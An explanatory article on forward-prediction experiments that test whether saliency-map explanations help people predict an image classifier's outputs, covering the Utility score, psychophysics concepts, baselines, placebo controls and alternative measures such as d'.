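# Testing image-classifier explanations by having people predict the classifier

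## What is a forward-prediction experiment, and what does it take from psychophysics?

A forward-prediction experiment tests how well people can predict a machine-learning model's output. Researchers use it to find out whether an explanation of the model is helpful. On a typical trial, a participant sees a photograph of a dog-like animal standing in snow and chooses which label the model will give it, "husky" or "wolf". The correct answer is the label the model gives, so if the photograph shows a husky and the model outputs "wolf", the correct answer is "wolf".

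The model here is a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of several classes. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the husky-and-wolf test with a classifier that relied on the background (snow or grass) rather than the animal. Participants first studied other photographs together with the classifier's outputs, and some groups also saw explanations. Someone who has worked out that snow goes with "wolf" will correctly predict "wolf" for the husky in the snow, while someone who judges by the ears and muzzle will wrongly predict "husky".

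The explanation is usually a saliency map, or heatmap, which is an overlay marking the regions of the image that led to the classifier's output. The algorithm that computes the map is called an attribution method. A gradient map shows how much the classifier's score for a class would change if each pixel changed very slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activity in a late layer of the network, weights each one by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds them up and stretches the sum over the image. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.

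These methods produce maps with different levels of detail. Colin and colleagues point out that a gradient map can break one large area into scattered dots, while Grad-CAM and occlusion are too coarse to pick out details such as the veins of a leaf. All of these maps show only which parts of the image mattered. A map can highlight an ear without indicating whether its shape or its colour mattered, so the participant has to compare several maps and infer a rule.

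### Why prediction should reveal understanding

If a person has grasped the rule a model follows, they can apply it to cases they have not seen. Colin and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. They say people consider it interpretable because a user can form a mental model of it and predict its output for any input. Inferring understanding from good predictions is less secure, because a person's rule of thumb may happen to agree with the classifier on the test images. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to predict as evidence of understanding but hold that no single ability captures understanding in full, which seems sensible.

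The standard name for the task, forward simulation, comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed, among other things, simple experiments with lay people. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired one. They also listed binary forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations, so it collects opinions and involves no prediction.

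Both simulation tasks have changed since. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward task shows participants the explanation while they predict the output, and some explanations almost reveal that output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another, using film reviews and personal income records. They also changed the counterfactual task. Asking people to invent edits does not scale well, so their participants saw an edited input and predicted the model's output for it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines counterfactual simulation this way and uses it to test explanations of language models. The husky-and-wolf test is a forward task.

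Researchers often say that such experiments measure *simulatability*, but they use the word in two senses. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used it strictly, to mean that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Size matters more than type under this definition, so Lipton denied that linear models or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, since either can be too large for anyone to work through. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the strict sense and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Hase and Bansal use the word more loosely, to mean that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and forward-prediction experiments test only this looser sense. A deep image classifier may well be simulatable in the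 looser sense if its behaviour follows a simple pattern, such as labelling animals in snow as wolves, even though nobody can work through its arithmetic, with or without a heatmap.

The psychology behind the test comes largely from Tania Lombrozo, whom Colin and colleagues cite for the view that explanations serve learning and generalisation. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, give the example of a poisonous mushroom. A person who explains the toxin by a metabolic process will suspect other mushrooms that share the process, while someone who explains it as a defence against fungus-eating animals will suspect mushrooms with similar predators. In their experiments, participants read about invented things, such as a plant whose speckled pattern came from a gene and attracted butterflies. Everyone read both facts, but those who explained the pattern by its function were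 more likely to extend its properties to other things with the same function. The matching effect for mechanisms was weaker. In a related study, *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) found that prompting people to explain examples of artificial categories helped them discover a broad rule more than having them describe the items, think aloud or study freely.

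This work supports the choice of measure but gives much less reason to expect that heatmaps will do well on it. Lombrozo's participants produced or read explanations in words, about causes and purposes, whereas a saliency map is a picture that someone still has to turn into a rule. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *The Hazards of Explanation* that explaining encouraged people to overgeneralise and hindered their learning when a pattern had exceptions, as patterns in a classifier's behaviour often do.

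### What the experiments borrow from psychophysics

Colin and colleagues call their studies psychophysics experiments. Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus, and it goes back to Gustav Fechner's work of 1860. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, describe a typical task, gap detection. A listener hears two bursts of noise, one of which contains a short silence, and must say which one. This is a two-alternative forced choice, so a listener who hears nothing and guesses will be right half the time. The experimenter varies the length of the silence (the stimulus level) over a long series of trials and plots the proportion of correct answers against it. That curve is the psychometric function. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of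 psychophysical sampling procedures* gives it in a general form, here slightly shortened:

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the stimulus level and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate $\gamma$ is 0.5 with two alternatives, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ allows for errors unrelated to the stimulus, such as those caused by inattention. The threshold is the level at which the listener reaches a set score, usually 75% correct. If there are no lapses, 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so $F$ equals 0.5 at that threshold.

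Forward-prediction experiments take the form of their trials from psychophysics. The experimenter controls which images people see and what accompanies them. Participants must choose an answer, and the score expected from guessing is known. Each trial is short enough to run in a series, which can include catch trials with an obvious answer to identify inattentive participants. In the husky-and-wolf test, Colin and colleagues offered two classes, so guessing would score 50%. They also picked images so that the classifier was wrong on half, which means that a participant who names the animal shown instead of predicting the classifier's answer would also score 50%.

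Forward-prediction experiments leave out the stimulus level. Nothing in the husky test corresponds to a longer or shorter silence, so there is no threshold to find and no psychometric function to fit. Colin and colleagues do plot accuracy against the number of photographs studied, but that curve shows learning, not sensitivity. Forward-prediction experiments also collect less data per person. Witton and colleagues estimate that a full psychometric function may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels. Each participant in the husky test made about twenty predictions, which is enough to compare groups but not to say much about any one person. Baer and colleagues come somewhat closer to the classical design because they varied the correctness of the explanations across four levels, though each participant saw only one level.

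Other papers use the word *psychophysics* differently. *PsyPhy* (2016) uses it in its full sense, transforming images by degrees and comparing response curves, but its observers are vision models. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses it for crowdsourced tests of how easily people can match images to a single artificial neuron. That paper puts the cost of one earlier study of this kind at $12,000 and proposes an automatic substitute for the participants.

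One study of saliency maps did use a graded stimulus. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed 62 people photographs of angry and happy faces in which only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest were visible. The share of visible pixels rose from 5% to 60% in ten roughly logarithmic steps. Accuracy differed most between the three methods at around 15%, where guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, did best and the plain gradient did worst. The paper plots accuracy at each level but fits no function. Participants could also answer "I don't know", which presumably explains how accuracy could drop to 20% on the most heavily masked faces, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

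Their participants, however, named the emotion on the face instead of predicting the classifier's answer. Once more than 45% of the pixels were visible, people made no mistakes, while the classifier was right only about 60% of the time. If Biessmann and Refiano had scored these same answers as predictions of the classifier, only about 60% would have been correct.

### Early experiments with visual question answering

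Some of the earliest forward-prediction experiments with images, reported in *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), used a visual question answering model. Such a model receives an image and a question in ordinary English, and this one picks its answer from a list of 1,000. Its mistakes have a pattern. For example, if the question is about the colour of the grass and the picture has no grass, the model tends to output one of the picture's dominant colours.

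The researchers began by asking 88 people with no experience of the model to predict whether it would answer various questions correctly. They were right 59.88% of the time, slightly less than the 61.52% they would have scored by always predicting success. They were too optimistic, expecting a correct answer about three-quarters of the time.

The main experiment in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) added practice before the test. Each of the 280 participants was given a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", and 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. One task was to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The other was to pick the model's exact answer from the full list, often for images to which the question did not apply. After each practice trial, some groups learned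 what the model had done. Nobody received feedback during the test.

| | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 58.29% (always "correct") | 31.43% (the model's commonest answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Fifty examples with feedback raised accuracy by 13 points on the easier task and by 30 on the harder one. Part of the larger gain required no understanding of the images, because a participant could reach 31.43% just by learning the model's most common answer and always guessing it. To gain the other twenty points, people had to connect features of a picture with the model's output.

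None of the explanations produced a statistically significant change on either task, whether people saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. Some groups saw bars for the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers themselves removed. Others saw Grad-CAM maps or attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave to parts of the image and words of the question. But the groups were small. In the 2017 version, each combination of task and explanation had fourteen participants, which is enough to detect a 30-point effect but could easily miss a five-point one.

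The maps did contain information about the model's failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict those failures from the question and the Grad-CAM map, and it reached 73.14%, compared with 65% for a network given ordinary image features instead of the map. But these networks learned from tens of thousands of examples, while people had only fifty. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and see patterns that were not there. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder describe the same hazard in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, a study in which people learned to predict how individuals behave.

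In a side experiment from 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues let some participants practise on montages of 4 to 16 images that all drew the same answer from the model. During practice, participants were right 68.7% of the time with montages and 49.3% with single images. On the test, where everyone saw single images, the montage group scored 41.6% and the ordinary feedback group 51.1%. Study material that makes patterns in the model's answers look obvious can leave people worse at predicting it, and measuring only the practice phase would have ranked the two methods the wrong way round.

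Hase and Bansal later criticised this work and other early studies for explaining the same items that participants had to predict. They also said that no previous evaluation had included a baseline group who saw the same examples without explanations. The first criticism applies to the groups who saw explanations during the test, but not to the 2018 group who saw them only in practice. The participants who practised with feedback alone look very much like the baseline group that Hase and Bansal thought was missing.

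## How does a study-then-predict experiment run, and how is usefulness calculated?

Colin and colleagues ran three experiments with the same protocol, which at least two later studies have reused. One was the husky-and-wolf test. Another used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, and the third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. Each experiment had about 240 participants, roughly thirty in each of eight groups. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. Testing one explanation method on one pair of classes cost about $50.

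Colin and colleagues offered only two classes at a time to keep the mental load low. They point out that researchers can turn any problem with more classes into a choice between one target class and everything else.

### From practice to test

Every participant first practiced on a simpler version of the task with pictures of cats, which checked whether they could use heatmaps to infer a rule. The researchers formed the groups only after this practice, so even people in the no-explanation baseline had already seen heatmaps.

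Participants then received instructions and took a short quiz. In the fox experiment, Colin and colleagues told participants that the AI made mistakes, that it had answered "red fox" half the time and "kit fox" the other half, and that they would have to put themselves "in the shoes of the AI". One quiz question asked whether the AI was always right, since someone who thinks so would name the animal in the picture instead of predicting the AI's answer. The analysis included only people who passed both the practice session and the quiz on the first attempt.

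Each participant then joined one of eight groups. Six groups saw maps, each from a different attribution method: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The baseline group saw no maps. The last group, an uninformative control, saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, computed without using the classifier.

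The main experiment had three sessions, each with five training trials and then a test on seven new images. On each training trial, participants saw an image and the classifier's output, and those outside the baseline group also saw a map. They only had to study what they saw, whereas people in the experiment by Baer and colleagues made a prediction on every training trial before learning the answer. Colin and colleagues also left out the true label because they thought it served no purpose and could bias people.

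On each test trial, participants saw only the image and predicted which class the classifier would output. The test images had no maps because a map can reveal the answer. Baer and colleagues mistakenly write that these participants predicted from the explanations alone. Over the three sessions, each person studied fifteen images and made twenty-one predictions.

During the test, the session's five training examples stayed at the top of the screen, in what the researchers call a *reservoir*. Hase and Bansal had reported that memory load could affect the results of such experiments. With the examples in view, a participant who does badly is more likely to have failed to find the rule than to have forgotten the examples. The reservoir held only the latest five examples to avoid crowding the screen, so participants in the last session had to remember the other ten if they wanted to use all fifteen.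 Each test also included a catch trial, which repeated one of the training images while its answer was still on screen.

### Utility-K and Utility

Colin and colleagues call the participant a *meta-predictor*, someone who predicts the predictor. They write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output on an image $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ for the answer of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations. The usefulness of an explanation method after $K$ images is then

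$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Each probability is the chance that a person's answer for a new image matches the classifier's output, regardless of the image's true label. The researchers estimate it from a group's prediction accuracy. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a score of 1.2 means that people who saw explanations made 20% more correct predictions than the baseline group.

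The zero in $\psi^{(0)}$ means that the baseline group studied no explanations, though it did study the same $K$ images with the same outputs. In the husky-and-wolf test, an untrained person who named the animal would score about 50%. If 50% were the denominator, the baseline group itself would have a Utility of 1.23, and the maps' Utility would include everything that people can learn from the outputs alone. In the notes to their software, Colin and colleagues say they want to know whether maps help people "beyond simply observing how it classifies images".

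The Grad-CAM results for huskies and wolves show how the calculation works:

| | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with Grad-CAM maps | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy of the baseline group | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Utility-K | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

Between the first session and the second, the Grad-CAM group's accuracy rose by eight points, but the baseline group's rose by more than ten, so Utility-K fell. A drop in Utility-K therefore does not mean that people got worse at predicting the classifier.

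Colin and colleagues say they calculate each method's overall Utility score as the area under the curve of Utility-K against $K$. Joining the three Grad-CAM points with straight lines gives an area of 13.3, or 1.33 after dividing by the curve's width of ten images. The published score is 1.34, which is the plain mean of the three ratios. The mean weights the three sessions equally, while the area gives the middle session twice the weight of the first or the last.

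*CRAFT* (2022), a later paper from an overlapping team, describes the score differently again, as accuracy averaged over the three sessions and divided by the baseline group's average accuracy. For Grad-CAM this also gives 1.34. For Integrated Gradients, the mean of the three ratios is 1.16, while average accuracy divided by the baseline average is 1.15, the published figure. *CRAFT*'s description therefore seems right, although Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which reprints the experiment, still defines the score by area. The choice of definition changes these scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, but it would matter more if the sessions had different numbers of training images.

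### What the single score combines

Colin and colleagues wanted one number that would reflect both whether an explanation is accurate and whether people can use it. A complete list of the classifier's parameters would be perfectly accurate but too complicated for anyone to predict anything from it. A map that always highlighted the animal's muzzle would be easy to understand, but it would teach people the wrong rule about a classifier that relies on snow. Both explanations would lead people to make wrong predictions on new images, which lowers the score. The score doesn't depend on whether participants like the explanation.

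A low Utility does not show which fault caused it. When maps failed to help with the foxes, Colin and colleagues had to measure the maps' accuracy and visual complexity separately to look for a cause.

Averaging over sessions also hides how people's scores change as they learn. In the fox experiment, people who studied Gradient × Input maps scored 50.0%, 57.6% and 62.6% in successive sessions, against 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% for the baseline group. The maps' Utility of 0.95 suggests they were slightly harmful, though the people who studied them were ahead by the last session. The differences between groups in that experiment were not statistically significant, so this may be chance, but a method that really did help only after people had studied fifteen images would get a similar score.

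A group average also hides differences between people. When Baer and colleagues made explanations less correct, fewer participants predicted accurately, but accuracy did not fall evenly across the group. An average of 75% can mean that everyone half-learned the rule, or that half the group learned it perfectly and the other half is guessing. Utility is the same in both cases, even though they are quite different findings about the explanation.

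### The ceiling on the ratio

Within a single experiment, dividing by the baseline changes very little. Every group's average accuracy is divided by the same number, so the methods keep their order and a significance test gives the same result as it would on plain accuracy. The division causes problems when someone compares scores from different sets of images.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible Utility-K depends on how well the baseline group did. Baseline accuracy was 55.7% after the first session with huskies and wolves, so perfect prediction would have scored 1.80. It was 78.6% after the last session with leaves, which lowered the maximum to 1.27. Grad-CAM's 1.39 for five husky and wolf images is therefore higher than any explanation could have scored in that leaf session.

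This affects comparisons between the published scores. SmoothGrad participants made 40% fewer errors than the baseline group in the leaf experiment and 32% fewer in the husky and wolf experiment, yet SmoothGrad's Utility is lower for leaves (1.13) than for the animals (1.20). Colin and colleagues also pool Utility scores from all three experiments to argue that maps help less when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. The differing ceilings make that comparison less clear, but they cannot explain why maps didn't help with the foxes, because the baseline group there averaged about 60% and had plenty of room for improvement.

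*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows the ceiling effect more directly. It reran the protocol with 465 people, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers, to test a method that outlines the image regions on which a classifier's internal features depend. Participants who studied these explanations predicted the classifier with 96.8% to 99.2% accuracy for otters and beavers, which gave a Utility of 1.10. For huskies and wolves, their accuracy was only 74.8% to 91.0%, but the Utility was higher, at 1.25. The baseline group had reached 92.2% on otters and beavers by the last session without any explanations, which left little room for improvement.

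Any error in the baseline also carries over into every score. Thirty people answering seven questions each give 210 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error on a baseline of 55.7% would be about 3.4 points, and a shift of that size in either direction would put Grad-CAM's first ratio between 1.31 and 1.48. *CRAFT* reused the baseline figures from the 2022 experiments for its own new groups. Colin and colleagues had presented this as an advantage of giving each participant only one condition, since researchers can add new methods later without retesting the old ones. Reusing the baseline saves money, but if that one group of thirty happened to do poorly, every method compared with it looks better than it is.

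### Other ways of scoring

The simplest alternative is to subtract performance without the explanation from performance with it. By this measure, Grad-CAM scored $77.6 - 55.7 = 21.9$ percentage points in its first session. *WeNLEX* (2026), a paper on explanations of chest X-ray classification, describes earlier work with text that scored explanations this way. A difference is easy to understand, but it treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 94% to 99%. It also has a ceiling, since with a baseline of 92.2%, no explanation can add more than 7.8 points.

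A chance-corrected score takes account of guessing. Suppose that a participant knows the classifier's output for a share $k$ of the images and guesses between the two classes on the rest. The expected accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)/2$, which rearranges to

$$k = \frac{p - 0.5}{1 - 0.5}$$

Guessing now scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the first husky-and-wolf session, the Grad-CAM group scored 0.55 and the baseline group 0.11. The ratio of these scores, nearly five, is misleading because it is mostly due to the baseline being so close to zero. Their difference is safer to use, but with two classes it is just twice the difference in accuracy.

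The correction also assumes that people who do not know the answer guess at random. In forward prediction, they often follow a wrong rule instead. One such rule is to name the animal in the image, which scores 50% in the husky test only because of how the researchers chose the images.

The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, and separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one answer. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of warning labels on AI-generated images, makes the case for it on the grounds that accuracy mixes the two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise uses $d'$ as a main outcome in an experiment on AI assistance. For the husky test, let $H$ be the share of "wolf" outputs for which a participant answers "wolf", and $F$ the share of "husky" outputs for which the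 participant wrongly answers "wolf". Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and $c$ measures the preference for one answer. Someone with $H = 0.75$ and $F = 0.25$ is right 75% of the time and has a $d'$ of 1.35 and no bias. Someone with $H = 0.95$ and $F = 0.45$ is also right 75% of the time if both outputs are equally common, but has a $d'$ of 1.77. This second person tells the two outputs apart better and loses points by saying "wolf" too readily.

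The formula assumes that each image gives the participant an impression of how likely "wolf" is, and that the participant answers "wolf" whenever the impression is strong enough. These impressions form two normal distributions, one for each classifier output, and $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The standard model requires both distributions to have the same spread (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026). This is a strong assumption when participants are testing rules such as "snow means wolf", which either apply to a photograph or do not.

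People are probably more likely to go wrong by naming the animal than by favoring one class, at least when the instructions say that the classifier gave each answer half the time. $d'$ does not correct for naming the animal. If the classifier were right about 80% of the images of each animal, a participant who always named the animal would have a $d'$ of 1.68 without having learned anything about the classifier.

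In a short experiment, a participant may also catch every "wolf" output, which gives $H = 1$ and makes $z(H)$ infinite. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) moves perfect scores half a trial away from the limit. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to everyone's number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. With this second adjustment, the highest possible $d'$ depends on the length of the test. A perfect participant scores 3.38 after ten trials of each kind and 5.16 after a hundred.

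The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. The table below applies each score to the last session of the experiments by Geng and colleagues. The $d'$ figures are approximate because they are calculated from group accuracies, assuming no bias.

| | Husky vs. wolf | Otter vs. beaver |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 70.3% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy with explanations | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| Ratio (Utility-K) | 1.29 | 1.08 |
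| Difference | 20.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Difference after correcting for chance | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Share of the baseline group's errors removed | 70% | 90% |
| Difference in $d'$ | 1.62 | 1.98 |

The explanations helped more with huskies and wolves when measured by the ratio or either kind of difference, but more with otters and beavers when measured by the share of errors removed or $d'$. Reporting both groups' accuracies alongside any summary score is probably safest, because readers can then calculate everything in the table except an exact $d'$.

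Another option is to rank explanation methods without putting their scores on a common scale. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of human participants and held that prediction scores are comparable only within the same setting. They ranked the methods in each setting, counted each ranking as a vote, and then ordered the methods by how many others each one beat or tied with across all the votes. This avoids comparing ratios from different sets of images, but the votes don't record how far apart the methods were, so they separately tested the average differences in accuracy.

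Colin and colleagues checked whether better explanations made people faster, since speed could show a benefit even when accuracy was at its ceiling. They found no link between a method's usefulness and how long its participants took.

High baselines also cause trouble for significance tests. Geng and colleagues found that accuracies clustered near 100%, which violated the normality assumption of the analysis of variance that Colin and colleagues had used. They switched to rank-based tests, which do not need that assumption. But no test or formula can recover a difference between two explanations if nearly everyone predicts correctly with either, so the remedy is to choose harder images. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a follow-up to *ConSim*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gains from explanations on a task where predictions without them were least accurate.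 They recommend including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, which spreads the scores out.

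## What should the comparison group see?

People can learn a fair amount about a classifier from images and outputs alone. In Colin and colleagues' husky-and-wolf test, participants who saw no explanations predicted 55.7% of the classifier's outputs correctly after five training images and 62.9% after fifteen. In the leaf test, accuracy without explanations rose from 70.1% to 78.6%. Few participants can have known the two plant families, so they probably started near 50% and learned most of what they knew from the first five images.

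With the foxes, the baseline group's accuracy was the same in the last session as in the first. Changes between sessions are noisy, though, because each session had its own seven test images and some sets may have been harder. The averages over all three sessions are steadier, at 61.6% for huskies and wolves, 75.2% for leaves and 59.9% for foxes, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Grad-CAM group averaged 82.5% on huskies and wolves, more than 32 points above guessing but only 21 above the baseline group. Over a third of the maps' apparent benefit therefore came from the examples.

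### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | What its participants study | What a higher score with explanations shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing (the score comes from arithmetic) | People know something about the classifier, from whatever source |
| No-explanation baseline | The same images and outputs | Adding the explanations helped, through their content or through extra attention |
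| Uninformative control | The same images and outputs, with maps unrelated to the classifier | The content of the explanations helped |
| Rival explanation | The same images and outputs, with another kind of explanation | One explanation is better than the other, though both may be useless |

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and concluded that how useful the maps appear depends heavily on what they are compared with. Müller calls chance perhaps the weakest comparison, but none of the studies that used it found that people with saliency maps did better than guessing in every condition.

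People who know nothing about a model don't necessarily score at chance. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants chose between an image's true label and one other label, and the classifier had misclassified 59 of the 89 images. Anyone who always chose the true label would have matched the classifier on only 34% of the images.

Uninformed people can also beat chance. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different spot. They asked which copy would more strongly activate a given unit, a pattern detector inside a neural network. Participants who had seen no examples of what activates the unit were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered would have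 scored 63%.

A no-explanation baseline deals with both problems, and *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that most studies use one. But people who see explanations also have more to look at, and may simply pay closer attention. The survey describes an experiment in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even when the reason gave no information. It also cites a proposal to replace the no-explanation baseline with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information.

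Replacing the no-explanation group with a placebo group seems unwise, because the placebo might itself help or mislead people, and researchers would have no baseline to detect this. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a baseline without explanations and, for studies that compare methods, another with random or otherwise different explanations.

The eye-catching maps in the experiments by Colin and colleagues are one kind of placebo. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which tested written explanations, used real explanations generated for a different prediction as another kind. Participants judged how large a model's error was. Their accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with a mismatched one, and none of these differences was significant. Confidence rose with the right explanations. It also rose with the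 mismatched ones, but that increase fell just short of significance.

Mismatching makes the placebo look like a real explanation. An eye-catching map may look quite different from a Grad-CAM map, so comparing them could partly measure the effect of appearance. Swapping Grad-CAM maps between images would avoid that, although participants might notice if a map highlights an empty patch of sky.

Comparing two explanations only with each other shows which is better, but not whether either one helps. On foxes, the plain gradient had a Utility of 1.00 and Grad-CAM 0.90, so someone comparing just those two groups might have recommended the gradient. But people who saw gradient maps predicted the classifier no better than the baseline group did.

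### Is a wrong explanation worse than none?

Colin and colleagues said that their uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier, and they took this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. The remark has travelled. Fel repeats it in the doctoral thesis, and Müller's review reports that people did worse with these maps than without any. The scores give it little support:

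| Average over three sessions | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-explanation baseline | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative control | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Difference | −3.0 points | +1.6 points | −3.8 points |
| Utility of the control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves and slightly worse on the other two sets. But with about thirty people per group making 21 predictions each, the standard error of such a difference is around 2.8 points, even if every answer is independent. Nearly all of the gap on foxes comes from the last session, when the control group dropped to 48.5%. The two groups were within a point of each other over the first two sessions. Colin and colleagues tested each group against the baseline on the first two image sets, and the only significant differences they report are improvements.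 On foxes, the eight groups did not differ significantly.

The control was meant to test whether looking at any overlay makes people study harder. If it did, the control group should have beaten the baseline, and it didn't. Grad-CAM's 21-point advantage on huskies and wolves therefore probably comes from what the maps showed.

However, the maps may not have been neutral. The most eye-catching thing in a photograph of a husky is often the husky, but the classifier relied on the snow. A map that highlights the animal could lead people to the wrong rule, which may explain the small deficit on huskies and wolves, if the deficit is real.

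Baer and colleagues ran a more controlled test by shifting the highlighted region of a graph away from the part that determined the answer. Average accuracy was 69.0% when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5% when it overlapped the right region by 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. There was no group without highlighting, so the results can't establish whether bad explanations are worse than none. But the researchers had made the relevant part of the graph hard to find by eye, so people without highlighting would probably also have scored near 50%, which would make the worst explanations useless but not harmful.

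### Testing the same people before and after

Hase and Bansal compared people with their own earlier performance instead of with another group. They set four requirements for a fair test:

- The test items must differ from the explained examples.
- There must be a baseline in which people see the same examples unexplained.
- The model must be right and wrong equally often.
- People must answer every item, because otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few inputs would have an unfair advantage.

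In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new items, depending on how much time they had. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new items again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. The change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction measured how useful an explanation was.

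The counterfactual test, which used edited inputs, also had two rounds. In both rounds, participants saw each original input with its true label and the model's output, and in the second they also saw an explanation of that output.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and lists the features with the most weight. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that flips the output. Prototype compares the input with a similar known case, and Composite combines all four. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for another dataset and method, and the researchers analysed 39 user tests with 2,166 responses.

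The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling users and items. The two dataset columns and the two test-type columns split the same responses in different ways.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
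| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME's gain on income records, which combines forward and counterfactual tests, could be from about 2 to 20 points. No method significantly improved forward prediction across the two datasets. With twenty comparisons at the 5% level, about one should be significant even if none of the methods work, so two significant results are weak evidence that any do. The intervals are also wide enough that the study could have missed real benefits of several points, and Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

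Colin and colleagues object to the fixed order. By the second round, participants have studied the examples twice and have already thought about every test item once, so they might improve even if the explanations were worthless. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which is too strong a claim.

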